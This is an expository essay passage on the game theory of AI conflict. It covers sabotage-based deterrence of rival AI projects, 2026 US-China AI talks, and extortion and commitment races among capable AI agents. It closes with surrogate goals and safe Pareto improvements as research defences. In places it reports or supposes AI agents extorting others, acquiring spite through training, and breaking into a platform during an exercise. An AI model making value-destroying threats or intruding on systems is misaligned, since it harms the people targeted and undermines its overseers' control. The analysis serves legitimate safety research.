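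Suppose A thinks there is a 40% chance that B has begun a recursion, which would give B a 30% chance of success. Otherwise B's work is harmless. A's expected loss from doing nothing is 12, which is more than the 10 it would lose by sabotaging B, so it attacks. There is a 60% chance that the project it wrecks is harmless. B knows that A would attack either way, so it gains nothing from restraint.

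Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, which they say would create the same danger without MAIM. I am only partly convinced. Frightened governments might attack on bad evidence anyway, but a strategy that encourages them to prepare attacks and regard them as legitimate could make mistakes more common. Inspections would help a great deal by letting A spare the six harmless projects in the example, but both governments would have to agree to them first.

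### Red lines

Critics also complain that the proposal has no clear red line, a precise threshold beyond which a rival knows it would be attacked. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of strategies and open research questions, says that deterrence requires such lines and that other states must be able to monitor them.

Hendrycks and Khoja name the recursion as one such line, but they say deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have suggested that a cyberattack on critical infrastructure could lead to nuclear retaliation if it were destructive enough. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tried to find out. Governments could start with a vague line and clarify it through talks, and a mild act of sabotage could show that the other side had crossed it.

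Everyone would notice if a cyberattack shut down the American power grid, but a company that gradually hands its research over to AI systems may never reach an obvious moment when people have stopped being involved. Western governments exploited a similar lack of a clear line when they increased their military aid to Ukraine in small steps. A rival that waits for full automation could act too late, but if it responds to partial automation, it might have to attack every leading AI company.

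Abecassis worries that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections would let states set lines earlier, leaving more room for error. The first answer relies on forecasts of something nobody has observed, so the second matters more.

### Failure, delay and escalation

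Sabotage may not work. If it had a 50% chance of stopping B, A would still face a 15% chance of losing 100. Including the 10 it loses by attacking, A's expected loss would be 25, which is still less than the 30 from doing nothing. If sabotage were sure to stop B but had a 10% chance of starting a war in which A would lose 100, A's expected loss would be 20, so it would still prefer to attack. If sabotage carried both risks, A's expected loss would be 35, and it would do better to leave B alone. B may then doubt that A would attack.

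Sabotage may also only delay B's project. If B can rebuild every two years, A loses 30 by attacking three times, as much as it originally expected to lose by doing nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that sabotage would delay the dangerous projects for some years, until governments could set up a more reliable system of verification. So the value of the delay depends heavily on what governments do in that time.

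*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also says governments might be too slow to develop the means of sabotage, and questions whether leaders would use them. Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis likewise doubt that governments have enough foresight. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spying on rivals and preparing cyberattacks against them are routine work for security agencies, even when much less is at stake. But preparing an attack doesn't commit a president to ordering one, particularly if it could start a war.

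### Striking early

A state that can sabotage a project with little loss to itself today may worry that it won't be able to later. Suppose A could wait until it knew whether B had begun a recursion, and would then have to attack only 40% of the time. If A would still lose 10 by attacking later, it would lose 4 on average by waiting, compared with 10 by attacking now, so it would wait. But if B was strengthening its defences and A would lose more than 25 in a later attack, A would do better to attack at once.

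This helps explain why Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want data centres to stay vulnerable. As long as each side knows it can act later, it can wait for better evidence.

A full war could become attractive to a state that expects to grow weaker, as Powell explains. In his simplest model, a state that expects its chance of victory to fall by 60 percentage points prefers to fight immediately unless war would destroy more than 37.5% of the prize. Superintelligence could plausibly cause a shift that large. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a state such as Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. They again attribute this danger to the race, and think that agreed escalation ladders and inspections would reduce it.

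Wildeford and Delaney question how large the shift would be. They note that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, which makes it less likely that either could gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a recursion could greatly widen a gap of months. The disagreement matters because the case for both sabotage and preventive war is much weaker if the leader's advantage would be temporary.

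### Is the leading project the likeliest target?

Rivals fear a leading project more than a trailing one. In the example, A would sabotage a project with a 30% chance of success but ignore one with a 5% chance. The leader may also own the largest data centres, which are hard to hide.

But a leading project can also pay for better protection, and the government behind it may be able to retaliate. If this raised what A loses by attacking from 10 to 25, A would still attack. Above 30, A would rather accept the risk. So greater power first attracts attacks, by making the project more dangerous, and may later deter them.

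*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which generally favours deterrence over racing, warns that AI could help projects detect spies and resist hackers. Governments would then have only missiles to threaten one another with. Even if they attacked less often, each attack would destroy more and be more likely to start a war.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that the acceptable range of security is narrow. A project must be secure enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing its models, but not so secure that rival governments can't watch or sabotage it. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy defences, combined with a refusal to negotiate or allow inspections, as evidence of hostile intentions. Yet a company trying only to keep out thieves might build some of the same defences.

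I think a leading project is in the most danger when its defences are improving quickly but aren't finished, because its rivals would then have the strongest reason to strike before they lost the chance. The leader would also have less to gain by sabotaging them in return, because their projects would be less of a danger to it. The sabotage in "mutual assured malfunction" is mutual only while the competitors are fairly close.

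### What the United States and China have agreed

MAIM is a proposal by private individuals. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, has urged policymakers to implement it. The 2026 talks on AI between the United States and China dealt with more modest measures.

In September, Chinese and US officials discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The two governments planned another exchange by the end of November.

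Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two countries. He expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

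Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks included this, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The Czech article adds that President Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 to leave decisions about using nuclear weapons to people.

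Such an agreement could matter for MAIM because it would stop either country from letting an AI system independently launch a missile strike on a data centre. But it wouldn't restrict how either country develops AI. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology, while Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want the United States to compete in AI. They object to a bid for monopoly, though a rival might struggle to distinguish such a bid from a determined effort to stay ahead.

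The United States already tries to slow China's progress by restricting its access to chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Analysts told CNA that China was prepared to respond to further restrictions with its own. Export controls do no physical damage and are much less likely than sabotage to start a war. But like sabotage, they can benefit the country that imposes them, if it values delaying its rival more than the sales it gives up.

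The planned warning channel could help with one danger in the proposal, that a government might mistake an accident for an attack. Technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason to use it. This had already happened in July 2026, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If agents like these got into a Chinese data centre, an early explanation from Washington might prevent retaliation, as Kennedy's letter about the stray U-2 may have helped to do in 1962.

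Triolo adds that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can manage for now. A verified halt would require far more than they have announced. A government could use the channel to report an accident and still keep quiet about a recursion, and sharing testing methods wouldn't let the other side check for one.

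## Threats against human values among highly capable AI agents

Governments and criminals made most of the threats in the earlier cases. AI agents may also make and face threats if people let them control large resources and bargain for them. Suppose one agent represents people who want to protect animals, another a religious movement, and a third a mining company. Each is much better than any person at predicting the others and finding deals. Nobody has seen agents like these bargain, so we rely on models, arguments and what we know about threats between people.

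### Threats to resources and threats to values

A threatener could target a delegate's resources, for instance by threatening to sabotage its factories. It could also target the things the delegate's principal values for their own sake, which Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, calls an overseer's "terminal values". If the delegate represents animal lovers, the threatener could breed thousands of animals on its own land and threaten to torture them.

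Threats to values can do much more damage than threats to property, because the target can lose more than it owns. A group with 50 units of property loses at most 50 if someone destroys its property. A threatener that uses its own resources to create something the group hates could cause a far larger loss. Guards and locks also help less, because the harm can happen anywhere.

Suppose the threatener can spend 2 units either to destroy 10 units of the group's property or to commit an act of cruelty that the group considers as bad as losing 200. In Nash's settlement, the group pays half the difference between what the two sides would lose if the threat were carried out. It would therefore pay 4 to protect its property. It would pay 99 to prevent the cruelty, but it has only 50 units, so it hands over all of them. If the two sides fail to agree, their combined loss is 12 in the property case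 and 202 in the cruelty case.

A group that cares about what happens everywhere is more vulnerable to threats than one that cares only about its own possessions. Its wealth still matters, since a threatener gains little from a group that has little to hand over. The most tempting target would be a rich group that cares strongly about things it doesn't control.

### How threats could spoil moral trade

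Delegates with different values also have a lot to offer one another. In *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) think that trade between people with different moral views could produce enormous value. As an analogy, they describe a multi-millionaire who collects Julius Caesar coins. He has a tiny share of the world's wealth but could buy most of the coins, because few of their owners care about them as much as he does.

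In the same way, people with ordinary moral views might be content with the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to a minority of utilitarians, who want to create as much wellbeing as possible. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Advanced AI could make such deals easier. According to Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill's summary of the essay, it might allow "iron-clad contracts" and make the resources needed to arrange a deal tiny compared with the gains.

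Contracts that nobody can break would also help extortionists. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. She could instead threaten to destroy something he likes or to withhold her help, but Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that a threat like the one against the animals usually gives her more leverage for the same resources.

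Carrying out even a few threats could cancel the gains from trade. Suppose 99% of all resources go to good uses, and each percentage point produces 1 unit of value. The remaining 1% goes to carrying out threats, and does 100 times as much harm as it could have done good. The total is 99 − 100 = −1, slightly worse than if nothing had existed.

A figure like 100 could come from a moral view that gives suffering much more weight than happiness. Someone who weighs them equally would get the same total if terrible things took a hundredth of the resources needed to make equally wonderful ones. The table shows the total under other assumptions, on a scale where a future with no executed threats is worth 100.

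| Harm per unit, compared with good | 0.1% of resources go to executed threats | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 99.8 | 98 | 80 |
| 10 times as much | 98.9 | 89 | −10 |
| 100 times as much | 89.9 | −1 | −910 |

A small chance of a very bad outcome can lower the expected value as much as a small but certain harm. With the weight of 100, suppose there is a 90% chance that nobody ever carries out a threat and a 10% chance that executed threats take up a tenth of all resources. The expected value is again 90 − 91 = −1.

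The loss depends on how many threats fail and how many each group faces. Suppose each group has 100 units of resources and faces one threat, which the threatener would spend 2 units carrying out. If one threat in ten fails and is carried out, this uses 0.2% of resources, and even with the weight of 100 the total only falls to about 80. The total reaches zero if about half of the threats fail. If each group faced ten threats, it would reach zero at a failure rate of only 5%.

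Extortion could also ruin a good future even if no threats are carried out. People with the best values may be the least willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that law would reliably prevent this. Most legal systems punish blackmail and release people from contracts they signed under duress, but none rules out every value-destroying threat. Groups that expect to profit from threats would also have to accept a law against them.

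### Which moral views make threats so serious?

The argument depends heavily on how we add up good and bad. On some views, value has a ceiling, so once the world contains enough good things, adding more doesn't make it better. On others, twice as much happiness is always twice as good.

If there is a ceiling on value, it matters whether we subtract the bad from the good before or after applying the ceiling. Imagine a future with a million units of resources, of which 1% go to executed threats, and a ceiling of 100. If each unit spent on threats does one unit of harm and every other unit does one unit of good, there are 990,000 units of good and 10,000 of harm. Subtracting first leaves 980,000, which is above the ceiling, so the future is worth 100. If we cap the good at 100 before subtracting the harm, the future is worth −9,900.

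The last column below shows whether Moorhouse and MacAskill think the future would be "mostly great", meaning it achieves most of the value it could. They assume that "a small but meaningful fraction" of resources goes to carrying out threats.

| View | Total in the example | Mostly great? |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling applies after subtracting harm, equal weights | 100, the maximum | Likely |
| The same, but harm weighs 100 times as much | −10,000 | Unlikely |
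| Good has a ceiling of 100 and harm a limit of −100, counted separately | 0 | Unlikely |
| Good has a ceiling and harm has no limit, counted separately | −9,900 | Unlikely |
| No ceiling, equal weights | 980,000 out of 1,000,000 | Uncertain |
| No ceiling, harm weighs 100 times as much | −10,000 | Unlikely |

The total for the fifth view assumes that everyone spends the remaining resources on what that view recommends. In practice, other groups would want those resources for other purposes, and trade helps less when every group always wants more of the same thing. The conclusion about this view therefore has little to do with threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if nobody carried out threats, only the views without a ceiling would still fall short.

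Someone has much less reason to worry about executed threats if they give good and bad equal weight, think both take the same resources to produce, and subtract the bad from the good. Moorhouse and MacAskill are very unsure which view is right. They conclude that we should try hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires significant sacrifices, because most of the views they consider are sensitive to them.

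They don't estimate how many resources executed threats would use, and they admit that they "have not particularly dug into this issue, despite its importance". They also say there is little public writing on it, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. Their argument shows how much could depend on threats but gives little reason to expect any particular number of them, since that number depends on whether capable agents would let threats fail.

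### The case for expecting capable agents to avoid conflict

Conflict wastes value, so agents that are very good at getting what they want should be good at avoiding it. Fearon found that private information and the inability to make binding promises are the two main obstacles to peace between rational leaders. AI agents might be able to remove both obstacles.

An AI agent could let a rival inspect a copy of it to check whether it is bluffing, which a president can't do. The inspection could reveal how much the agent would lose by fighting and which commitments it had made. Two agents could also bind themselves to a treaty by jointly building a successor whose only goal is to carry it out, which Clifton calls a "value handshake".

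The ability to prove one's strength may be enough for the other side to learn it. In the earlier example, B didn't know whether A had a 60% or 80% chance of winning a war, and made a low offer that risked war. If A could prove its strength, it would do so if its chance were 80%, to get a better offer. B would then infer that an A that proved nothing had a 60% chance, and could safely offer it less. The same reasoning works with any number of types. The strongest type proves its strength, then the next strongest does so to avoid being mistaken for a weaker type, and so on down.

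This can fail if an agent can prove its strength only by showing a rival how its secret weapons work. The agents could then send copies to inspect each other in isolation and report only what the two sides need to reach a deal. Clifton cites theoretical results that support the optimistic view. If agents have no secrets, can make commitments that depend on one another's, and can draw lots together, they can reach, in equilibrium, any efficient outcome that gives each more than it could secure alone. Agents with secrets also have an efficient equilibrium if they can disclose what they know on condition that the other side commits to an agreement.

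Even an AI that didn't care about people might have reasons to leave them something. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models a superintelligence that can either trade with people or steal from them. If people can punish it, it trades as long as they would lose less by punishing a theft than by ignoring it. If they can't punish it but can move to a rival AI's territory, each AI has to limit what it takes. If there is no rival, a patient AI still leaves people enough to keep producing, so that it can take more later. Thompson also argues that an AI with no long-term stake in humanity might pay in advance for goods that people would otherwise refuse to make.

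These reasons apply to an AI that wants what people produce. Threats to values work differently, because the threatener profits from what people fear. A ruler who takes too much damages his own tax base, but Alice loses no income when she mistreats animals on her own land.

### Why ability may not be enough

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) examine how this optimism could be mistaken. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as people can. Clifton et al. agree that AGIs could be much better than people at sharing information and making commitments, but they doubt that this would always prevent conflict.

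An agent may have to redesign itself before others can inspect it, and it may not think it has the time. Suppose an agent that stays opaque faces a 10% risk of a conflict in which it would lose 100, so it expects to lose 10. If it would lose 15 because a rival got ahead while it redesigned itself, it stays opaque. Its rival reasons the same way. Neither would fall behind if both slowed down together, but because both are opaque, each would have trouble checking that the other was slowing down.

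AI systems might also be able to start a destructive conflict years before they can design trustworthy successors or examine one another's inner workings. During those years, they would be little better than people at solving Fearon's problems. The language models in Payne's simulated crises had the easier task of telling an opponent that an escalation was an accident, and none of them did so.

Even very advanced agents may find some things hard to verify. Clifton imagines two vast AI civilisations in the far future. Each one's willingness to fight might depend on so many details that the other could learn it only by running simulations that take a lot of computing power. Neither could be sure that the other had revealed its real motives rather than a convincing imitation.

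Perfect commitment and perfect disclosure might bring peace, but partial progress towards them could make things worse. An agent that can't commit to carrying out its threats may see no point in making them, because nobody would believe it. If it learns to make believable commitments before it learns to tell how its targets will respond, it will make more threats, and some of them will fail.

Agents may also have preferences that make conflict more attractive. In the earlier dispute over a prize worth 100, A and B each lost 10 by fighting and could agree on any split that gave A between 50 and 70. Suppose each now enjoys the other's losses from fighting half as much as it dislikes its own. This makes war 5 units less bad for each, so they can agree only on splits that give A between 55 and 65. With this smaller range, a misjudgement or an overconfident demand can more easily cause a war.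 A taste for risk could have a similar effect.

Training could produce spiteful preferences by accident. Suppose two agents would each score 10, and developers keep whichever scores higher. An agent that learns to give up one point to cost its rival three would win 9 to 7, even though its own score has fallen. Evolutionary biologists use similar reasoning to explain how spite can evolve in animals. AI systems could also learn vindictiveness from records of human behaviour, including behaviour that people regret. At the extreme, an agent might prefer punishing a rival forever to accepting anything less than its favourite settlement. Clifton and his co-authors consider this unlikely, but milder spite would still make every other cause of conflict worse.

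### Commitment races

Even completely transparent agents with no desire for conflict could make incompatible commitments. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face. Clifton's earlier agenda lists the payoffs, with the first driver's first.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver drives on |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
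| First driver drives on | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If two drivers are heading toward each other and one visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other does best to swerve. Each therefore wants to throw out the wheel first, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash. Suppose a driver who keeps the wheel always swerves. Throwing it out is then the better choice on average if the chance that the other driver is doing the same is below 10%. Two drivers who each put that chance at 5% would both throw out the wheel, and both would have underestimated the risk. AI agents with similar training might be especially prone to this mistake, because they could reach the same conclusion at the same time.

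Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, generalises this to any agents that choose actions purely for their future consequences. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to believable threats unless they are worried enough about their reputation. Among such agents, the first to commit can control what the others do.

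An agent comes second if it learns of or predicts the other's commitment before making its own, even if it acts earlier by the clock. An agent may therefore want to commit before thinking much about its rival, because thinking could reveal a commitment that it would then have to accept. The agents would all do better if everyone learned more before committing, but each one gains by committing early.

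In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs each decide to punish bullies severely. One considers it bullying to demand more than Nash's bargaining solution gives, and the other uses a rival standard, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and fight an all-out war, although neither set out to exploit the other.

Suppose A and B have to divide 100 units. A always wants more, but B has no use for more than 50. Nash's solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the gains in proportion to the most each could get, which is 100 for A and 50 for B, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A has committed to Kalai–Smorodinsky as its standard of fairness and B to Nash, they demand about 117 units between them, and each regards the other's demand as extortion.

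Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents could make this mistake, because the pressure to commit early could make them decide before they were wise enough to avoid it. Brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but he argues that AIs may differ because an AI could bind itself just by changing its code, and some AIs may be harder to retaliate against and care less about their reputation. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and who was lucky that she couldn't commit to it.

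Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, and nobody has shown how common they would be. His argument applies best to agents that know little about each other and bind themselves irrevocably before they meet. Agents already in contact could talk before committing.

Letting rivals watch each other has mixed effects. A country that monitors its neighbour closely might spot a doomsday device before anyone turned it on, which would help prevent simultaneous commitments. But Clifton points out that a driver has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if nobody can see him do it. The law already limits some commitments. For example, a threatener usually can't arrange for the state to lock him up if he backs down.

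Agents could also commit to a second procedure for settling the matter if their first demands are incompatible, and a third if that fails too. Another approach, which Clifton credits to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, helps agents that disagree about what is fair. Suppose you think a 50–50 split of 100 is fair, and the other side demands 60. You accept slightly less than five times out of six. The other side then gets a little under 50 on average, so it gains nothing by asking for more than you consider fair. If it sincerely believes that 60 is fair, you still reach a deal most of the time.

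An April 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), took a more confident view, arguing that an agent could resist pressure by refusing to simulate its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author added a note about a "potentially fatal flaw" and retreated to a weaker claim, that the proposed method could keep a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. That would still help in the example above, where the demands exceed the total by only 17. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Clifton's agenda, released a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, a kind of failsafe for incompatible commitments.

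### Never giving in

A target might avoid all this by being an agent that never gives in to threats. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes Yudkowsky's argument that a rational agent should do at least as well for itself as a rock. A rock can't respond to a threat, so nobody gains by threatening one. An agent that gives in attracts threats, and in Clifton's threat game it gets −5, while a rock gets 0. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent benefits from being able to respond to offers of trade, but "doesn't benefit from building into itself a capacity to respond to threats".

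The argument that refusing to give in deters threats is persuasive when the threatener can see the target's policy before deciding whether to threaten. Governments that refuse to pay kidnappers rely on the same reasoning, with mixed success. An AI agent might do better because it could prove its policy by letting others inspect it.

But a threatener can also commit to punishing refusal before it knows anything about its targets, just as the target committed to refusing before it knew anything about its threateners. When they meet, both keep their commitments, and the payoffs are −10 and −2. Threateners that know targets never give in have no reason to make this commitment, but one that commits before learning this may wrongly expect targets to give in.

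Whether refusing is the better policy depends on how often this happens. Suppose every threatener would threaten an agent that gives in, but refusal would deter some of them. The rest would make and carry out their threats anyway. In Clifton's game, a target that gives in loses 5 each time, while one that refuses loses 10 whenever it meets an undeterred threatener. Refusing is better if fewer than half of the threateners are undeterred. For the group that would hand over 50 to prevent cruelty it considers as bad as losing 200, the limit is 25%. If the cruelty were as bad as losing 1,000, the limit would be 5%. Threats to values therefore make refusal much riskier, even though they also make deterrence more valuable.

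DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but finds several popular arguments for this overconfident. DiGiovanni distinguishes what is best *ex ante*, before an agent knows how things will turn out, from what is best *ex post*, once it knows. The distinction matters for the comparison with a rock because an agent has to choose its policy before it knows which threateners it will meet. If it always refuses, it will be glad of that policy if they are all flexible, but will regret it if one is stubborn.

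A target could compromise by giving in occasionally. Clifton's threatener profits only if the target gives in more than 2/7 of the time, so a target that gives in 28% of the time still deters it. Against a threatener that can't be deterred, this reduces the target's average loss from 10 to 8.6. But if a threatener would spend 2 to extract 50, it profits even when the target gives in just 4% of the time. To deter it, the target has to refuse almost always, so the compromise saves very little.

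Refusal also fails to deter a threatener that can't tell what the target will do. A delegate may be too complex for others to inspect, or it may not want to reveal its weaknesses. It can then only claim that it never gives in, and this claim proves as little as it would coming from a human target.

Refusal also fails to deter a threatener that gains from the harm itself. Yudkowsky makes an exception for agents that will accept losses to punish others for how they make decisions, and spiteful agents are a problem for the same reason. Others may profit from the harm more directly. Suppose the mining company's delegate announces that it will poison a river unless the animal lovers pay it to stop. This is a warning if mining there is profitable and the poison is a by-product, and paying the company to mine elsewhere could then benefit both sides. It is a threat if the company chose the river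 only because the animal lovers would pay to save it. A delegate that refuses all threats has to work out which it is facing, and the company has an incentive to make its threat look like ordinary business.

People may also overrule their delegates. A principal might calmly approve a policy of refusing threats, then see the first pictures of suffering animals and order the delegate to give in. A threatener that expects this will direct its threats at the principal, however firm the delegate is. The principal could give up the power to intervene, but then nobody could stop the delegate if it mistook a reasonable request for extortion.

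## Surrogate goals, which redirect a threat to something harmless

A delegate that refuses every threat will sometimes face a threatener that carries one out anyway. A surrogate goal could make that outcome harmless to the delegate's principal. The principal gives the delegate an extra goal that the principal doesn't care about, and hopes that threateners will target that goal instead of something the principal values.

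*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has an AI agent that responds to threats for him. He tells it to treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as exactly as bad as her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, and she keeps her bargaining position because the agent is as likely to give in as before. If it refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100, as she would have anyway, but Bob's business is unharmed. Other people hardly lose either, because burning banknotes doesn't destroy the goods the money could have bought.

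Caspar Oesterheld had the idea in 2016 but didn't publish it, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines someone who fears death threats and therefore makes herself care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead. Such spheres would almost never exist otherwise, so the goal doesn't interfere with the rest of her life. Few people could change their own values this way, but developers might be able to build a surrogate goal into an AI system from the start.

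Surrogate goals only limit the damage when a threat fails; they don't prevent extortion. Bob's agent may still give up the market, and the woman may still pay to stop the sphere.

### Why the threatener would switch

Clifton adds a surrogate goal to the threat game. Each cell below lists the target's real payoff, the payoff its delegate acts on, and the threatener's payoff, in that order.

| | Threaten the true goal | Threaten the surrogate goal | No threat |
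|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate gives in | −5, −5, 5 | −5, −5, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Delegate refuses | −10, −10, −2 | 0, −10, −1.9 | 0, 0, 0 |

If the delegate gives in, the threatener gets 5 from either threat. If the delegate refuses, the threatener loses 2 by harming the true goal but only 1.9 by harming the surrogate. The surrogate threat is therefore never worse for the threatener, and it is better whenever the delegate might refuse. If the delegate gives in half the time, the surrogate threat is worth 1.55 to the threatener on average, compared with 1.5 for the threat against the true goal.

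The delegate treats both threats as a possible loss of 10, so it responds to them the same way. But the target loses nothing when the threatener carries out the surrogate threat. The combined loss falls from 12 to 1.9.

The saving grows with the harm the original threat would have done. The combined loss would fall from 102 to about 2 for the large target in the earlier examples, and from 202 to about 2 for the group that considered an act of cruelty as bad as losing 200. But the target would still hand over just as much when its delegate gives in, so a powerful target could still lose a great deal to extortion.

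If both threats took the same resources, the threatener would have no reason to prefer threatening the surrogate goal. The principal could make the delegate slightly less willing to give in to threats against the true goal, instead of making the surrogate threat take fewer resources. But a threatener that hadn't heard about the surrogate would then face a delegate that refused threats against the true goal more often than its principal wanted.

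### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) generalizes the idea. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in the delegates' instructions that leaves no principal worse off, however the delegates would have played the original game, so the principals don't need to predict what their delegates would have done.

In their main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. If both commissions send armies, the countries fight a devastating war. A country could make its demand without an army, but an armed rival could then invade it, so no sensible commission would choose this.

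The two governments can agree to new instructions under which neither commission may raise an army, but each must treat a clash of demands as if it were a war. The governments could arrange this by paying the commissioners according to the middle column below.

| | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions act on | What the countries really get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
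| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands. If those demands would have started a war, both countries now get 1 instead of −3, and otherwise their payoffs stay the same.

Suppose each commission would have made its demand a quarter of the time, as in one equilibrium of this game. There would be a one in sixteen chance of war, and each country would get 0.75 on average. The new instructions raise that average to 1. The governments don't need to know any of these probabilities to see that they benefit, which is useful because they might never agree on them. If each expected the other to back down, neither would accept an ordinary compromise.

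Each government has to make its instructions conditional on the other's, because otherwise one could send an army against a rival that had promised not to raise one. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the new instructions can be a Nash equilibrium if each side can read the other's instructions and respond to them. The original game must also be one that would give each side at least as much as it could guarantee itself against an opponent trying to hurt it as much as possible.

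Some safe Pareto improvements need only one side to change its instructions. Surrogate goals are attractive partly because the target can adopt one while the threatener just pursues its own interests.

### What the result assumes, and how later work relaxes it

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume two things about the delegates. First, a delegate never chooses an option if another would serve it better no matter what the other delegates do, and removing the worse option from the game doesn't change how the delegates play. Second, delegates play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs.

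The first assumption could fail if the delegates can make their own commitments or expect to meet again. The second could fail if the names of the options affect their choices. Schelling noticed that people often coordinate on whatever option stands out, and "send the army" may stand out more than "send the leader". Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a full description of the game should include any such context.

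Their method also requires each side to trust that the other's delegate is following its new instructions, which is difficult if nobody else can observe how the delegate decides. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies promises that others can check afterwards. The players promise to take certain real actions depending on the result of a "token game", which has no effects of its own, and then play it. An observer only needs to check whether they took those actions. Nobody has to inspect the players' reasoning or change their goals.

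Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, also let the players promise payments. In one example, a version of Chicken, the drivers crash if both dare, and each gets −9. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the one who swerves gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. The second driver can also concede completely, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second driver would normally never choose this, because swerving is always better.

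A token game lets the drivers use that option and share the proceeds. If the first driver's token is "dare" and the second's is "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays back 3, so they get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. If both tokens are "swerve", the payment is 4 and each driver gets 4. If both tokens are "dare", they draw lots between crashing and swerving, with a 5 in 12 chance of a crash. Each then gets −2 on average instead of −9.

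The new game keeps some chance of a crash so that the drivers' incentives stay the same. Every payoff is half the original plus 2.5, which leaves those incentives unchanged. If the drivers removed the crash altogether, each would have more reason to dare. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that their extensions, especially payments, made safe Pareto improvements much more common and larger than earlier methods did.

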